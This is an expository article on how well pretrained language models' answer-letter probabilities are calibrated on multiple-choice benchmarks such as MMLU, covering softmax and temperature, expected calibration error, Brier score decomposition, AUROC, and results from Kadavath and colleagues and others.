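# Calibration of pretrained language models on multiple-choice benchmarks and what it shows

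## Base models, lettered answers and two readings of a probability

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of a text. If the text is an exam question followed by lettered options and the word "Answer:", the candidates include the option letters, and the probabilities the model gives those letters are in effect its forecast of the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared such forecasts with the results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that large models are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which a model gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a similar finding for GPT-4 before it was trained on human feedback, and both companies found that such training makes calibration worse.

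The 70% could measure how strongly the model believes that an option is true, or it could estimate what an answer key will say, without any belief about the subject of the question.

### From text to probabilities

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A capital B can be a token by itself. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model outputs one probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1.

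A base model, or pretrained model, is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. At each position in a very large collection of documents, the model receives the preceding tokens and outputs probabilities for the next one, which a loss function compares with the actual next token. The usual choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions, to lower the loss, and the process repeats.

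This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false, but a model with low loss must still encode a good deal of geography in some form, because "France" is a common continuation of "Paris is the capital of". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give similar examples from chemistry, computer code and logic, where predicting the next token well requires something like competence in the subject.

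What would a perfect base model look like? Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe pretraining as distribution estimation. Write $p_S(y \mid x)$ for the probability that text $y$ follows text $x$ in the source from which the training documents come. The ideal model has

$$p(y \mid x) = p_S(y \mid x)$$

for every $x$ and $y$. If a phrase continues one way in 30% of cases in that source, the ideal model gives that continuation 30%. For a continuation of several tokens the model's probabilities multiply: the probability of "George Washington" is the probability of "George" times the probability of "Washington" once "George" is in place.

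The probabilities themselves come out of a final step called the softmax. Before that step the network computes a score for each token, its logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Keeling and Street give the conversion from the logit $x_k$ of token $k$ to its probability $p_k$ as

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user sets. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the order of their logits, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Only differences between logits count, since the ratio of two probabilities is $p_i/p_j = e^{(x_i - x_j)/T}$.

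Lowering the temperature below 1 gives the most likely token a larger share of the total probability, and near zero that token gets almost all of it. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution until, in the limit, every token is equally likely. The order of the tokens never changes, so a model's top-ranked answer can stay the same while its apparent confidence changes with a setting that lies outside the model. Keeling and Street regard $T = 1$ as the least arbitrary temperature at which to read the probabilities because training typically uses it.

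### Reading off a lettered answer

Kadavath and colleagues gave the model questions in the format below. The example uses their question but replaces their wrong options, Barack Obama and Michael Jackson, with more plausible ones.

```
Question: Who was the first president of the United States?
Choices:
 (A) John Adams
 (B) George Washington
 (C) Benjamin Franklin
Answer:
```

Suppose that a small base model receives this text and that, at temperature 1, it gives 0.18 to the letter A, 0.63 to B and 0.09 to C. (The numbers are invented.) The remaining 0.10 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary: "George", perhaps, or a line break, or thousands of tokens that make no sense at this point. To get a forecast over the three options alone, one drops the remainder and divides each letter's probability by the sum for the three letters. For B this gives

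$$\frac{0.63}{0.18 + 0.63 + 0.09} = 0.70.$$

The table shows the result for all three options, along with what the same logits would yield at two other temperatures.

| Option | Logit | Probability in the whole vocabulary, T = 1 | Renormalised, T = 1 | Renormalised, T = 0.5 | Renormalised, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) John Adams | 3.69 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| (B) George Washington | 4.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
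| (C) Benjamin Franklin | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The answer-token probability is the probability that a model assigns to an option's letter as the next token after the question. Calibration studies usually renormalise it, dividing it by the total probability of all the options' letters.

Without lettered options, a correct answer can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right, and a model that splits its probability between them assigns neither string the full probability of the answer. Wagner and Abend describe the same problem with a coin toss, where "heads" competes with "the coin landed on heads". Lettered options largely remove this competition because each answer corresponds to a single token. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the options appear before the model answers, and would not expect calibrated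 probabilities otherwise.

The lettered format shows only how likely each option is relative to the others, assuming that one of them is right. If we put Obama and Jackson back in place of Adams and Franklin, the probability for Washington should rise towards 1, though nothing about Washington has changed.

### MMLU and its answer key

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their models on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to test what models learn in pretraining. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing examination.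 MMLU has about 15,900 questions, and its test set contains 14,079 of them, with at least 100 for each subject.

Every question has four options and an answer key, which gives the letter the benchmark counts as correct. The prompt opens with a line saying that multiple-choice questions on the subject follow, with answers. It may then give up to five solved questions, each with the letter from the answer key filled in. The question to be answered comes last, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues take whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored 43.9% with solved examples, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%, a figure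 that is partly an educated guess.

MMLU answers are scored as correct when they match the key, so where the key contains a mistake, the mistaken letter counts as right and the true answer as wrong. The solved examples also make the prompt look like a worksheet with the answers filled in. A base model that continues such a document well will tend to produce the letter that a worksheet of this kind would have in that place.

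Most people never use a base model directly. Developers first turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. One kind is instruction tuning, in which they train the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. Another widespread kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

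### Belief about presidents or prediction of text

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a claim that is true or false. Someone who takes an umbrella because they are fairly sure it will rain has a high credence in rain. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish credences from beliefs about chances. Having 99% credence that Paris is in France means being very sure that it is, whereas thinking there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France means having an opinion about a probability. According to Keeling and Street, researchers who speak of a language model's confidence generally mean it literally, as an internal state that is the same kind of thing as human confidence and helps explain what the model does.

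The 0.70 on option B can be read as the model's degree of belief that George Washington was the first president of the United States (the credence reading) or as its estimate of the probability that the letter B comes next in a document of this kind (the text-prediction reading). The accuracy of the credence depends on who was in fact the first president, while the accuracy of the prediction depends on what such documents contain. If a well-known quiz had a misprint in its answer key and many websites had copied it, a high probability on the misprinted letter would be a good prediction of the text but a poor degree of belief about the presidency.

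Researchers often use the language of the credence reading without defending it. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, also show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is true or false, and they write that the probability of "True" "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the idea formal. It represents the model's view of things as a probability measure $P$ over a space of possible states of the world. In each state, every question $x$ has some answer $A_x$, and the model's credence in an answer $y$ is

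$$c(x, y) = P(A_x = y),$$

the total weight of the states in which $y$ is the answer. All questions share one space, so the credences constrain one another: the credence that Washington was the first president cannot exceed the credence that he was a president at all. On this account output probabilities are one means of eliciting the credences, which leaves open that they elicit them badly.

An answer-token probability belongs to a letter and a credence to a proposition, so the credence reading needs a rule that leads from one to the other. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle. Hofweber and colleagues propose one for yes-or-no questions. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, $as(p)$, and of all that dissent, $ds(p)$, and set the credence to

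$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If replies like "yes" and "indeed" total 0.60 and replies like "no" total 0.15, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80, which is the same renormalisation as for the letters. But the formula gives a number for any language model, and Hofweber and colleagues do not think every such number measures a belief. In their view, a model that has only been pretrained on ordinary text generally has no beliefs to measure.

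The text-prediction reading needs no further assumption, because it treats the probability as what training makes it, a prediction of text. An example from Wagner and Abend shows how the two readings differ. Suppose a model is asked whether the Earth is flat or round, and it gives "round" a probability of 0.8, "flat" 0.1 and "not sure" 0.1. These figures follow a 2022 survey of American adults. They may be an excellent estimate of what people say, but read as credences they would mean that the model has serious doubts about whether the Earth is round.

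The choice of reading also bears on whether a model internally represents more than its output shows. On the credence reading, the model has an internal state about the world, and its output expresses that state. One can then ask whether the two ever differ, for example whether post-training can change a model's answer to a question without changing the underlying credence. The text-prediction reading allows for such a state, but on that reading a well-calibrated answer-token probability is no evidence of it. Anyone who suspects that a model represents the Earth as round while giving "flat" 10% needs other evidence. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say", and they see the most interesting cases in future systems that "know" something at odds with what people believe.

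*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines experimentally the gap between a model's internal state and what it says. It infers a "latent belief" for each case from many of the model's responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power remains when only the model's reply to a direct request for a probability is used. The single reply preserves over 90% for the best models but much less for weak ones. However, the latent belief is a variable in a statistical model of the responses, so the 90% measures how well one output summarizes many others, not how well it reflects an internal state. The figure also applies to probabilities that a model writes out in words or digits, which may differ from the ones it assigns to the letters of an exam question.

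## What calibration is and what its score leaves out

The test of calibration compares the model's probabilities with the share of its answers that match the answer key, whichever reading of the 70% is right. Researchers can therefore agree on how well calibrated the model is even if they disagree about whether it has beliefs.

### The definition and the curve

Draw a question at random from some large set, and call the option to which the model gives the highest probability its top answer. By the definition in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $p$ from 0 to 1,

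$$\Pr(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{model gives it probability } p) = p.$$

The left-hand side is a share of the questions in the set, so calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. A single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, and about three in ten of the answers that a calibrated model gives a 70% probability should be wrong.

The definition extends to the options that the model ranks lower. Each option of each question then counts as a separate forecast that the answer key lists its letter, and a fraction $p$ of all options given probability $p$ should be correct.

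No finite test can check this exactly. Probabilities such as 0.7013 hardly ever repeat, so at most values there is only one answer, and its "share correct" is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore group similar probabilities into bins. Kadavath and colleagues build their calibration curves as follows:

1. For every question, record the probability of each option and whether the key names that option. A hundred questions with four options give 400 such pairs.
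2. Sort the pairs by probability and cut the list into 10 bins of equal size, here 40 pairs each.
3. Average the probabilities in each bin. This is the horizontal position of a point on the plot.
4. Compute the share of options in the bin that are correct. This is the vertical position.

For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point below the diagonal means the model was overconfident in that range, and a point above it means the model was underconfident. The plot is also called a reliability diagram. Guo and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so when bins differ in size, a point far from the diagonal may rest on three answers or three thousand.

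### Expected calibration error

The usual way to reduce the curve to one number is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

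Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ the total number of predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the mean probability of all predictions in the bin. The table applies the formula to the top answers of an invented model on 100 questions.

| Bin | Answers | Mean probability | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
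|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.92 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

$$\text{ECE} = 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.00 + 0.4 \times 0.07 = 0.053$$

The model's probabilities are off by about five percentage points on average. Its low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high, but the expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show the direction of these errors.

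Two variants give large gaps more weight. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, though they find it very sensitive to the choice of bins. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 0.065 here. Kadavath and colleagues report it alongside the ECE and consider it better founded in theory but less common.

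### Choices that change the number

Suppose we put all 100 answers from the table into a single bin. Their mean probability is 0.713 and 71 of them are correct, so the ECE falls from 0.053 to 0.003. The model hasn't changed. The ECE falls because the model's underconfidence in one range now cancels its overconfidence in another. Merging bins can never raise the ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reports that the measured error of image classifiers rose as the number of bins increased. It also shows that no finite number of bins can measure the true error of a model whose probabilities vary continuously.

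Very narrow bins can make a model look worse calibrated than it is, because the fewer answers a bin holds, the further its share correct will stray from the true rate by chance. If the true rate is 70%, the share correct differs from it by about 11 percentage points on average in a bin of 10 answers, and by about 1 point in a bin of 1,400. Dividing a model's top answers on the whole MMLU test set into ten equal bins puts about 1,400 in each, but a subject with 100 questions supplies only 10 per bin. The ECE adds up absolute values, so these chance gaps don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a sizeable error on a 100-question subject.

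The placement of the borders between bins also affects the score. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8. If a model's confidence is nearly always close to 1, most of its answers land in the last bin and the other bins carry little weight. Equal-count bins spread the answers evenly, but they can't separate answers with identical probabilities. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) uses ten equal-count bins and reports that GPT-4o Mini, a post-trained OpenAI model, gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions. Sorted by raw confidence, those answers would fill four of the ten bins and more than half of a fifth. *TCE* (2023) criticises such binning rules as often heuristic. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, by Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, considers plots of cumulative differences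 as an alternative to bins.

A further choice is whether to count all options or only the top one. Kadavath and colleagues draw their curves from all options but compute their ECE from top answers alone, following what they take to be the convention, and they note that this makes the ECE larger. An example shows why. Suppose that a model always gives 0.85 to its top option and 0.05 to each of the other three, and that the top option is correct on 70% of the questions and each of the others on 10%. The gap is 0.15 for the top option and 0.05 for each of the others. Over top answers the ECE is 0.15, while over all options it is

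$$\frac{0.15 + 3 \times 0.05}{4} = 0.075.$$

The halving happens because the four probabilities sum to 1, and so do the four shares correct. If the top option's probability is higher than its share correct, the other three probabilities must fall short of theirs by the same total amount. If all three fall short, the four gaps add up to twice the top option's gap, so their average is half of it. *TCE* describes a related problem for calibration errors in general. When the outcome being forecast is rare, the error can be small for that reason alone, and a reader can't tell this from good calibration.

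Counting all options has the advantage of covering low probabilities. The calibration curve can then show, for example, whether options given a 5% probability are correct 5% of the time. A curve drawn only from top answers can't show this, because the top of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

Published results differ in which answer probabilities they include and how they bin them. OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 uses the probabilities of all four options on a subset of MMLU. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots only the selected answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) computes the ECE on MMLU over all four options with ten equal-width bins, while Anthropic's 2022 figures use top answers and equal-count bins. An ECE of 0.05 may therefore not mean the same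 thing in the last two studies.

### Calibrated guessing

Two models can have the same calibration error but very different accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions. Model A puts 25% on every option, picks at random and gets 25 right. Model B puts 90% on one option in 60 of the questions and gets 54 of those right. On the other 40, it puts 25% on each option, picks at random and gets 10 right. Both models have a top-answer expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly 0, although Model B gets 64 questions right and Model A gets 25. Model A would do just as well as it does now if the questions were in a script that its training data never contained, because it picks its answers at random.

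A hypothetical Model C gives the same answers as Model B but assigns each one a probability of 64%. It is right on 64 of 100 questions, so its ECE is 0 too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy every time. Because Model C's probabilities are all the same, they don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

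Model C lacks resolution, the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. A forecaster in effect sorts cases into groups and labels each group with a probability. Calibration measures whether the labels match the outcomes, and resolution measures how much the outcomes differ between groups. Model B sorts its answers into a group that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 25% of the time. Model C puts all its answers in one group, so it has no resolution even though the group's label is correct.

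### The Brier score and its three parts

Meteorologists met this problem long before there were language models. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that now carries his name. For a yes-or-no event it is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

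where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Applied to top answers, the event is that the model's answer is correct. Model A gives 0.25 each time, which costs $0.75^2$ on the 25 right answers and $0.25^2$ on the 75 wrong ones, for a Brier score of 0.1875. For Model B the same calculation gives 0.129.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

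$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when $p = q$. The ECE isn't proper in this sense. If Model B replaced its 90% and 25% with 64% on every question, it would become Model C. Its ECE would be no worse, but its Brier score would rise from 0.129 to 0.230. Log loss, which base models are trained to minimize, is also a proper scoring rule.

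Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose the forecaster uses $K$ distinct probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_K$ and issues $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, of which a share $\bar{y}_k$ turn out positive. Let $\bar{y}$ be the share of positive outcomes overall. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} (\bar{y}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

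The reliability term measures calibration and, despite its name, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. It is the square of the RMS calibration error. The resolution term is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. The uncertainty term is the score of someone who forecasts the overall rate every time. For Model B it is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304, and the resolution is

$$0.6 \times (0.90 - 0.64)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.25 - 0.64)^2 = 0.1014,$$

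which leaves 0.129.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the split by comparing the actual forecasts with two substitutes. The first replaces each forecast with the rate at which the event occurred when the forecaster gave that value, and the second always gives the overall rate. Reliability is how much the first substitute improves on the score of the actual forecasts, and resolution is how much it improves on the score of the second. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to all proper scores and shows that better-informed forecasts, under a precise definition of "better-informed", have more resolution.

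Real models rarely give the same forecast twice, so one has to bin the forecasts here as well. The three terms then add up to the score the forecasts would get if each were replaced by its bin average. Siegert shows that a residual remains whenever this replacement changes the score.

### Ranking answers with AUROC

Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.78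 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence levels, so inflating them without reordering them leaves it unchanged. Suppose Model D gives the same answers as Model B but assigns 99% where Model B assigns 90%, and 60% where Model B assigns 25%. The order is unchanged, but Model D's probabilities are badly wrong. The table compares the four models. The last column treats every option as a forecast. It assumes that each model divides the remaining probability equally among the other options and that the answer key does not favour any of them.

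| Model | Right out of 100 | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score, all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 25% on every option | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| B: 90% or 25% | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.230 | 0.129 | 0.84 | 0.103 |
| C: answers of B, always at 64% | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| D: answers of B, at 99% or 60% | 64 | 0.194 | 0.054 | 0.101 | 0.230 | 0.183 | 0.84 | 0.121 |

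Model D has a slightly better Brier score than Model A, although Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model D is off by 19 percentage points on average. This is a reason to measure calibration separately. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that proper scoring rules don't measure calibration directly and that models trained with them are often uncalibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports a pattern like Model D's in post-trained chat models.

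On top answers, Model C has a worse Brier score than Model A, even though it gets 64 questions right and Model A gets 25. In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends only on the weather, so all forecasters for the same days share it. Here the event is whether the model's own answer is correct, so each model has its own uncertainty term, and a model that is usually wrong can score well by assigning low confidence to its answers. The last column avoids this problem because exactly one option in four is correct whatever the model does, which gives every model an uncertainty term of 0.1875. In that column, Model C scores better than Model A. A top-answer Brier score is therefore safest for comparing models that give the same answers, and other comparisons should also include accuracy.

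Rankings by ECE and by accuracy can also conflict in real models. Among the base models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the larger of Google's Gemma 3 models has a worse ECE than the smaller one (0.103 against 0.062), but it answers more questions correctly (73% against 49%) and has a better Brier score.

### What a low error establishes

If a model has a low ECE on a large enough test, its probabilities should roughly match how often it is right on questions of the same kind. Someone who accepts only Model B's 90% answers can expect about one in ten to be wrong. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* tested a cutoff on models whose confidence it had first recalibrated. Rejecting every question with a confidence below $1 - q$ reduced the error rate on the remaining questions to roughly $q$ or less.

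A model can be calibrated on average over the questions in a test without being calibrated on each subject. Suppose that half of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are about history, where 90% of them are correct, and half are about law, where only 50% are. Together they are correct 70% of the time and add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE), but a lawyer who relies on the 70% will trust the law answers too much.

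The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) uses only two facts about each answer, its probability and whether it matched the key. ECE therefore doesn't depend on what the probabilities are about. Degrees of belief about the presidency and predictions of the next letter on a quiz sheet would get the same ECE if they had the same probabilities and the same matches with the key.

A model can have a low ECE because someone adjusted its probabilities after training. Guo and colleagues corrected overconfident image classifiers by choosing a single temperature for all predictions, using a separate set of labeled images. For one network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories, this reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin from 35.5% to 4.7%. The network's error rate stayed at 27.83% because its top answers didn't change. The information used to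 correct its probabilities came from the labels in the separate set. A base model read at temperature 1 has had no such correction, so if it is well calibrated, the calibration has to come from its pretraining or from the prompt.

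## What was measured on base models

Before 2022, researchers typically had to adjust language models' probabilities to get good calibration on question answering, as Kadavath and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. One such adjustment is fitting a temperature to labelled answers. GPT-3's calibration was poor in the first calibration test on MMLU, in 2020, which used its unadjusted probabilities.

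### GPT-3 and Gopher, subject by subject

In the paper that introduced MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy on each of the 57 subjects. When the prompt contained no solved examples (a zero-shot prompt), the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With solved examples (a few-shot prompt), the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. The researchers considered GPT-3 miscalibrated in both settings.

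The correlation is weak evidence about calibration, because it would have been perfect even if GPT-3's confidence had been 20 points too high in every subject. The gaps are more informative, but 24 and 14 points are the largest of 57 gaps, and chance contributes to them. In a subject with 100 questions, an accuracy of around 44% has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model could show a gap of 10 points in one of the smaller subjects. A gap of 24 points is well beyond that, but a gap of 14 is much closer.

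GPT-3 also assigned very high probability to some wrong answers. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it gave 97.5% to 23. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to a slightly different question.

A year later, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) used the same kind of plot, with one point per subject, for the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. It reached the opposite conclusion, that Gopher "produces a calibrated prediction", but the text gives no calibration error. With five solved examples, Gopher answered 60.0% of MMLU questions correctly, 16 percentage points more than GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3's prompt, Gopher's began with a statement that "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" was answering the questions, and its solved examples repeated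 the text of the right option after the letter. The better calibration could come from the model or from the prompt.

Gopher's result covered one benchmark and took up a sentence or two of a long report, but Kadavath and colleagues say it led them to try a variety of multiple-choice formats.

### Anthropic's four models

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models that Anthropic had trained on 850 billion tokens each. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages), LogiQA (logic problems), TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions) and every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests from many research groups.

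With lettered options, the largest model's calibration curves lay close to the diagonal on all of these tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, as the BIG-Bench collaboration had found for a wide range of other models. Calibration was typically good with no solved examples and better with five. The examples came from the test being run. For BIG-Bench they belonged to the same task as the question, but for MMLU they could come from any subject, so a question about law might follow examples from chemistry and history. Such examples can show a model what the answers look like, but will seldom teach it anything about the subject.

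Does a model have to be good at a task to be calibrated on it? To find out, Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for each BIG-Bench task. The tasks differ in their number of options, so they rescaled accuracy to make guessing 0 and a perfect score 1. With $a$ for accuracy and $c$ for the accuracy of guessing, this is

$$a_{\text{norm}} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

When accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a model that gets 62.5% on four-option questions and one that gets 75% on two-option questions both score 0.5. The plot showed no noticeable correlation between this score and calibration. For example, the models found LogiQA difficult, but the largest was still well calibrated on it.

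We'd hope to see this if the probabilities respond to the difficulty of a question. A model that doesn't know the answer can stay calibrated by spreading its probability across the options. However, the calibration error measured on a small task is partly noise, which would hide a weak correlation. Calibration was also fairly bad on some large tasks, whose curves Kadavath and colleagues show separately. The good curve for BIG-Bench as a whole is therefore an average over tasks on which calibration varies a good deal.

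### Writing the answer out

BIG-Bench's own format doesn't label the options with letters. Each option is on a line that begins with "choice:", and the model has to write out the full text of its answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was worse in this format, even though the model still sees all the options before it answers.

There are two plausible reasons. A written answer usually takes several tokens, whose probabilities multiply. If each of three tokens has a probability of 0.9, the answer gets 0.73, so a long option can get a lower probability than a short one just because of its length. The model can also split probability among different wordings of the same option.

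*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports calibration for written answers on three question sets. GPT-3's ECE was 0.038 on the set where it got 73.8% right, 0.189 where it got 40.5% right and 0.250 where it got 29.8% right. Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably lower the ECE. On the middle set, it was 0.117 with two examples, 0.244 with eight and 0.134 with 64. OpenAI offered both base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 at the time, so these numbers are only weak evidence about base models.

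### None of the above

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model could judge each option on its own merits, since an ordinary lettered question only requires it to compare the options. They replaced option D in the MMLU questions with "none of the above", which was therefore the right answer only where D had been right. They judged that the vast majority of the questions still made sense after this change, though a few did not.

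When "none of the above" replaced an ordinary answer as option D, accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" far too rarely. Calibration curves for option D alone suggest that the letter itself wasn't the cause, since the curve was much worse when D was "none of the above" than when it was an ordinary answer.

The question about the first president shows what makes the new option hard. Earlier, an invented model gave Adams 20%, Washington 70% and Franklin 10%. Now suppose that "none of the above" takes Washington's place:

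```
Question: Who was the first president of the United States?
Choices:
 (A) John Adams
 (B) Benjamin Franklin
 (C) none of the above
Answer:
```

The model's earlier probabilities imply that Adams is twice as likely as Franklin. That ratio still holds here, but it doesn't determine how much probability "none of the above" should get. To set that probability, the model has to recognise that neither man was the first president, either by recalling Washington or by rejecting both names directly. A model that can only compare the visible options with each other will prefer Adams because he is the better of the two wrong answers.

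Another possible explanation is that "none of the above" is rarely the right answer in the exams in training data. A model that had learned this would give the option a low probability regardless of what it could work out about the others. Solved examples in the prompt should correct this. If D is the right answer to a quarter of the questions, 20 examples from the altered test should include about five in which "none of the above" is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tried both five and 20 examples, and neither solved the problem.

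Later work found the same weakness in other models. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option in every question with "none of the above", so that it was always the right answer. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, no model chose it more than 48.5% of the time, even when it was also the answer to the solved examples. The paper's hypothesis is that models pick whichever option looks least wrong. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), additional training aimed at the problem raised accuracy on such questions only to 57.7%, well below accuracy on ordinary ones. Neither study is specifically about base models, but both suggest that the weakness isn't limited to Anthropic's 2022 models.

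A 70% probability on option B assumes that one of the listed options is right. This is always true of ordinary MMLU questions, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on them without being able to identify questions where every option is wrong.

### One answer at a time

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models can judge a single option by asking them if a proposed answer was true or false. They made two such items from each BIG-Bench question, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Answers it rated as almost certainly true were false more often than its probabilities implied. Results on MMLU were similar, and larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. They later used the same format to have models assess their own answers.

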